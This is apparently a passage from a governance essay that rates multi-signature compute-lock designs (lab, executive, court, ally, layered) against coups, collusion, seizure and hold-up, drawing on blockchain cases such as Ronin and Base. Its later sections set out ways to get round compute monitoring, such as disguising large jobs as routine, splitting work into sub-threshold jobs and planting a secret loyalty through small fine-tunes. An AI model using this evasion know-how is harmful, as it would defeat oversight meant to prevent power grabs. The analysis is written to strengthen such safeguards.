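A keyholder who stops one plotter may be useless against another, and may use the same key to demand concessions. Designers therefore have to compare whole compositions. Nobody has built one for AI compute, so the ratings below are judgments that rest on these assumptions:

- The lock covers nearly all advanced chips, including the firm's own, and applies to running models as well as training them. Changing the firmware takes at least as many approvals as the largest job. Licenses last seven days, and chips without one stop.
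- Keyholders outside the plotter's control refuse if they recognize the misuse. An ally has its own intelligence service, but a court knows only what the firm and the government tell it, unless the power grab is happening in public.
- A president can pressure a firm into approving a job within a few weeks. The president can silence a court in that time but can't make it sign.
- Soldiers can force anyone they capture to sign. Judges in several cities hold shares of the court's key, so capturing enough of them takes time.

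The second assumption is the most generous, because keyholders often won't understand what they are signing.

### Five compositions and seven threats

In all five compositions, five officers of the AI firm hold keys, and the firm approves a job when any three of them sign. As before, G is an agency of the executive branch, C is a court and A is an allied state. Replacing C with a legislature, or A with an international body, would give much the same results.

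1. Lab only: the firm's approval is enough.
2. Lab and executive: the firm and G must both approve.
3. Lab, executive and court: the firm, G and C must all approve.
4. Lab, executive and ally: the firm, G and A must all approve.
5. Layered: a very large job needs the firm and any three of four outsiders, namely G, C, A and an international body, B. Smaller matters need fewer approvals.

In the table, "blocks" means the plotter can't run a very large job and the police would stop anyone who tried to break the lock. "Delays" means the plotter lacks an approval but has the time or force to get around the lock eventually. "Fails" means the plotter can get every approval the job needs.

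The last row concerns outsiders who refuse lawful jobs to win concessions. A composition fails if one outsider can stop very large jobs alone, delays the grab if at least two must refuse together, and blocks it if outsiders can't stop those jobs at all.

| Threat | Lab only | Lab and executive | Lab, executive and court | Lab, executive and ally | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue insider | Blocks: needs two more officers | Blocks: also needs G | Blocks: also needs G and C | Blocks: also needs G and A | Blocks: also needs three outsiders |
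| Firm leadership | Fails: officers work for the plotter | Blocks: G refuses | Blocks: G and C refuse | Blocks: G and A refuse | Blocks: outsiders refuse |
| Self-coup | Fails: president pressures the firm | Fails: president also controls G | Delays: judges withhold approval | Delays: A refuses from abroad | Delays: C, A and B refuse |
| Firm and government together | Fails: firm signs alone | Fails: both plotters sign | Fails: court hears one side | Delays: A has its own sources | Delays: needs A or B |
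| Domestic armed seizure | Fails: officers within reach | Fails: officials within reach too | Delays: judges are scattered | Delays: A is abroad | Delays: A and B are abroad |
| Foreign seizure | Delays: officers are elsewhere | Delays: officers and G are elsewhere | Delays: all signers are elsewhere | Delays: all signers are elsewhere | Delays: all signers are elsewhere |
| Hold-up | Blocks: no outsider has a key | Fails: G can refuse alone | Fails: G or C can refuse alone | Fails: G or A can refuse alone | Delays: two must refuse |

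None of the five sets of keyholders can stop a plotter who commands police or soldiers. They can occupy the building and bring in engineers to get around the lock, or move the work to chips the lock never covered. Keyholders can only slow this down.

The lab-only composition does surprisingly well against a foreign army, because the officers probably work far from the captured site. In that row, the keyholders' distance from the site matters more than who they are. If the army also took the cities where the officers and officials work, the first two compositions would fail.

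The court has the same power in both cases but gets different ratings because the judges see different evidence. During a self-coup, they can see soldiers around the parliament and stop signing. When a firm and its government collude in secret, the judges see a classified request that the firm and the government both describe as lawful, much as the secret surveillance court did after 2001. The court's rating for secret collusion would improve to "delays" if someone inside the firm could warn the judges safely.

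People could reasonably dispute the lab-only rating for a self-coup. Anthropic kept refusing the Pentagon's terms in 2026, so a firm might hold out for longer than a few weeks. But the Pentagon turned to Anthropic's competitors, and if each firm's officers control only that firm's chips, a president needs just one firm to give in.

The rating for the executive's check on a firm's leaders may also be too high. It assumes that officials learn about the firm's internal jobs, which the government's June 2026 order against Anthropic largely did not affect, and that they don't use the firm's own AI to evaluate its requests.

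### The smallest groups that can authorize or halt

The next table counts signatures, first for misuse and then for stopping lawful work.

| Composition | Smallest group that can authorize misuse | Smallest group that can halt lawful use |
|---|---|---|
| Lab only | Three officers | Three officers |
| Lab and executive | Three officers and G | G |
| Lab, executive and court | Three officers, G and C | G or C |
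| Lab, executive and ally | Three officers, G and A | G or A |
| Layered, for very large jobs | Three officers and three outsiders | Any two outsiders |

The last column uses the earlier count of n − k + 1 refusals, which Tassa and Dyn apply to each compartment separately. In the layered design, that gives three refusals for the officers and two for the outsiders.

These counts overstate the protection when one person or company controls several keys. Ronin, a blockchain network, needed five of nine signatures to release funds. Ronin's *Community Alert* says that the company Sky Mavis ran four of the nine signers. In November 2021, an organization called Axie DAO, which ran another signer, let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to help the company handle heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. An attacker who got into Sky Mavis's systems in 2022 could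 therefore produce all five signatures.

Designers should therefore check how many keyholders share a boss or a country, as well as how many must sign. Base, a blockchain network from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, requires 9 of 12 keyholders to approve changes to its core software. Base's *Security Council* lists Coinbase and 11 outsiders, five of them in the United States as of February 2026. Four refusals block a change, so someone who could pressure all five American outsiders could stop any change. Forcing a change through would be harder, because even with Coinbase's help that person would have only six of the nine approvals needed.

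Legal separation doesn't guarantee independence either. Base says each member represents a separate entity, but several run businesses on its network, and one used to work on Coinbase's legal team. These members might find it hard to refuse something Coinbase badly wanted.

### How adding a keyholder can make things worse

Designers can require a new keyholder's approval in addition to the others, or accept it in place of another keyholder's. Requiring it never makes misuse easier to authorize, but it lets the new keyholder halt lawful work. Accepting it as a substitute can make misuse easier to authorize, but it doesn't give anyone a new way to halt lawful work.

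Adding G to the lab-only composition, for example, changes the rating for firm leadership from "fails" to "blocks" and the rating for hold-up from "blocks" to "fails". The addition gives no protection against a self-coup, because the president controls G. It helps the president, who can now stop the chips of any firm that won't cooperate.

Suppose the designers add the court but, to limit vetoes, let the firm run a job with approval from either G or C. Neither outsider can then halt the chips alone. But a president who controls G no longer needs the court, so the rating for a self-coup drops from "delays" to "fails". The firm's chief executive can also turn to whichever outsider is easier to sway.

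Requiring more approvals can also make a system less safe when safety depends on the keyholders acting. L2BEAT rates how far blockchain networks depend on their operators, and its *Stages update* gives an example from a network called OP Mainnet. The foundation behind the network could switch off the public system for challenging false records. A 13-member council then had seven days to reverse any false record, which took ten votes. The foundation could therefore steal users' money by bribing four members to do nothing. If reversing a record took all 13 votes, the foundation would have to bribe only one member.

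A compute lock also has safeguards that require action, such as canceling a stolen key or fixing a firmware flaw. A high threshold protects against bad approvals but makes these safeguards easier to sabotage, which is a good reason to use different rules for different actions.

### How the layered design works

The figures in this version of the design are illustrative.

| Action | Who must approve | Limits |
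|---|---|---|
| Routine job | One officer and any one outsider | Fewer than 1,000 chips |
| Very large job, weight export or firmware change | Three officers and any three outsiders | Licenses for jobs last seven days |
| Temporary renewal of a very large job | Any two outsiders | Seven days, at most twice in a row, with no change to the job |
| Protected baseline | Nobody | Approved models on 5% of each site's chips |

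An ordinary engineer needs signatures from one colleague and one outsider to test a small model, and the outsider could let software approve most such requests. A firm needs six signatures to train its next frontier model. It also needs six to copy its weights to another site, because nobody can take the weights back afterward.

Serving millions of customers also counts as a very large job. Six people would quickly tire of approving it every week, so after a full approval, any two outsiders can renew it for two more weeks. The firm then needs all six signatures about 17 times a year instead of 52.

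Easy renewal also weakens hold-up. If A and B refuse to sign until they get a concession, G and C can keep existing jobs running while all four negotiate. The work stops only if the dispute outlasts both renewals, and even then routine jobs and the baseline continue. Without the limit of two renewals in a row, a president who controlled two outsiders could keep an AI workforce running forever.

Keyholders' power to renew a license is worth little if they can't use it in time. Starknet, another blockchain network, lets any 3 of its 12 council members resume operations if the normal operator fails. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* says it is doubtful that they could do so quickly, because resuming operations takes a lot of infrastructure and coordination. Compute keyholders should therefore practice renewing a license with the firm's systems switched off.

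The baseline follows Aarne and Petrie's suggestion that there be uses nobody can revoke. L2BEAT proposes a similar test for blockchains, that users' basic protections should survive even if the council becomes permanently inactive. One respondent objected that this goes too far for networks at an intermediate stage, which should only have to recover with the help of an honest majority. The stricter test seems right for computers that hospitals depend on, because people could die while the keyholders argued.

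### Where the layered design is weak

Its biggest weakness is that a plotter can avoid the six signatures by making a very large job look routine. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But researchers tested the software with cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to fool it.

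Even 95% accuracy might not be enough. Suppose a data center runs 10,000 jobs a week, 10 of them are disguised, and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would catch nine or ten of the disguised jobs but also flag about 500 innocent ones, so only about 2% of its warnings would be correct. After investigating a few dozen innocent jobs, keyholders might well stop reading the warnings.

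Some dangerous work uses little compute. Ansari lists several ways other researchers have identified to get around compute thresholds, including giving an existing model a little extra training and transferring abilities from a stronger model. A little extra training can plant a secret loyalty, so a chief executive might need only one colluding or careless outsider to approve it as routine.

Many small jobs, approved separately, can also add up to a very large one. Fifty jobs of 990 chips each would use 49,500 chips, enough for about 6,000 copies of a model that needs eight chips per copy. Each job needs only one officer and one outsider, so a president who controls G could approve all of them with the help of one officer. The layered design would then fail to stop a self-coup even if everyone followed its rules.

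One remedy is to keep a running total for each owner and require the broader approval once it passes a limit. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours this way and issue warnings as the customer approaches a threshold. But a customer can split the work among several companies, so the companies would need to share their totals.

Random checks would help too, because a plotter who divides the work has more jobs to hide. Aarne and Petrie use a formula for the chance of finding sabotaged chips in a random sample, which also works for jobs. If inspectors check each job with probability p, the chance that they check at least one of n disguised jobs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Checking 5% of jobs would give them a 92% chance of examining at least one of the fifty, though they would still have to recognize the misuse.

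*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) instead suggests starting from the total chip-hours, an approach it calls compute accounting. Operators keep a register of what their chips are doing and must show that a large enough share of the chip-hours didn't go into a large training run. To check the register, a data center that both sides trust re-runs parts of some declared jobs.

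Accounting for chip-hours should work better against secret training than against a secret workforce. A site with 100,000 chips can do about 10^26 operations in a month. If the owner accounts for 95% of the chip-hours, the remaining 5% could do about 5 × 10^24 operations, or 1% of the largest known training run. But that 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips, which could run 625 copies of a model all month.

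Separating the chips has a similar limitation. The paper on verification also proposes small pods of chips, with outside connections too slow for the pods to train one model together. But copies of a finished model can still work in separate pods and send each other short messages. Pods may not prevent joint training for long either, since Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents.

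Firms will resist showing outsiders so much of their work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that a developer might establish certain facts about a planned run with zero-knowledge proofs, which are a cryptographic way to prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. According to Ansari, an earlier researcher considered these proofs too inefficient at this scale and preferred checks on a jointly trusted cluster.

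Small approvals can also add up through old permissions. An outsider who let the firm sign routine requests during a busy month might forget to withdraw that permission, as happened at Ronin. Giving every permission an expiry date would prevent this.

The broad rule for firmware also lets any two outsiders block the repair of a flaw in the lock. Designers could let two outsiders pause the affected chips for three days while the others considered the repair. This wouldn't help if the flaw also let chips ignore the pause.

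Outsiders could also use a pause to extract concessions, so L2BEAT requires that emergency pauses by smaller groups expire and that the group wait before pausing again. With a waiting period of 30 days, two hostile outsiders could stop the chips for 3 days in every 33. The waiting period would have to apply to all the outsiders together, because four outsiders could otherwise form six pairs that take turns, stopping the chips for 18 days in every 33.

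Finally, the baseline is available to plotters as well as hospitals. At a site with 100,000 chips, it would support another 625 copies of an approved model, no matter how many keyholders refused. Designers could limit it to named public services, but someone would then have to decide which services qualified.

### A captured court and a dependent ally

The ratings assume that a president can't make the court sign and that the ally is free to refuse. In the next table, a captured court signs or refuses as the president wants, and a dependent ally does what the host government wants. Ratings not listed stay the same.

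| Threat and composition | Original rating | Captured court | Dependent ally | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-coup: lab, executive and court | Delays | Fails | Delays | Fails |
| Self-coup: lab, executive and ally | Delays | Delays | Fails | Fails |
| Self-coup: layered | Delays | Delays | Delays | Fails |
| Firm and government together: lab, executive and ally | Delays | Delays | Fails | Fails |
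| Firm and government together: layered | Delays | Delays | Fails | Fails |
| Hold-up: layered | Delays | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A captured court changes only two ratings, partly because the court was already failing to stop secret collusion. The layered design still delays a self-coup, since the president controls only two of the three outsiders needed. But those two can renew existing jobs, so the president could keep an AI workforce for up to three weeks instead of one. The president can now also stop other people's very large jobs, because G and C are enough to block them.

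The dependent ally does more damage, changing four ratings. The least obvious change is to the layered design when the firm and its government collude. The deceived court was already signing, so the government (G), the court (C) and the ally (A) now supply all three outside approvals. The rule could withstand either a deceived court or an ally that isn't free to refuse, but not both together.

The ally's dependence probably wouldn't help domestic troops at first, because the ally depends on the government the troops are trying to overthrow. That could change within weeks if the ally recognized the new regime to keep its military protection.

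Giving more keys to bodies in the host country might not help against a captured court, because a president who had captured the court might also control a second court or the legislature. Aarne and Petrie similarly consider splitting a state's votes among several independent representatives, but expect states to have an incentive to make the representatives vote as a bloc.

An independent foreign keyholder would be more useful. If designers added D, a second ally that doesn't depend on the host, and required four of the five outsiders instead of three of four, a host that controls G, C and A would still need B or D. The layered ratings for a self-coup and for collusion would then return to "delays" even with both weaknesses. Stopping a very large job would still take two refusals, so neither B nor D would have a veto.

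The host could still block very large jobs, because it controls three outsiders and needs only two to refuse. A rule that also prevented this would have to let the firm, B and D run very large jobs together without approval from anyone the host government controls. The host country would then have no say over the data center's largest jobs, and it is hard to imagine a government agreeing to that.
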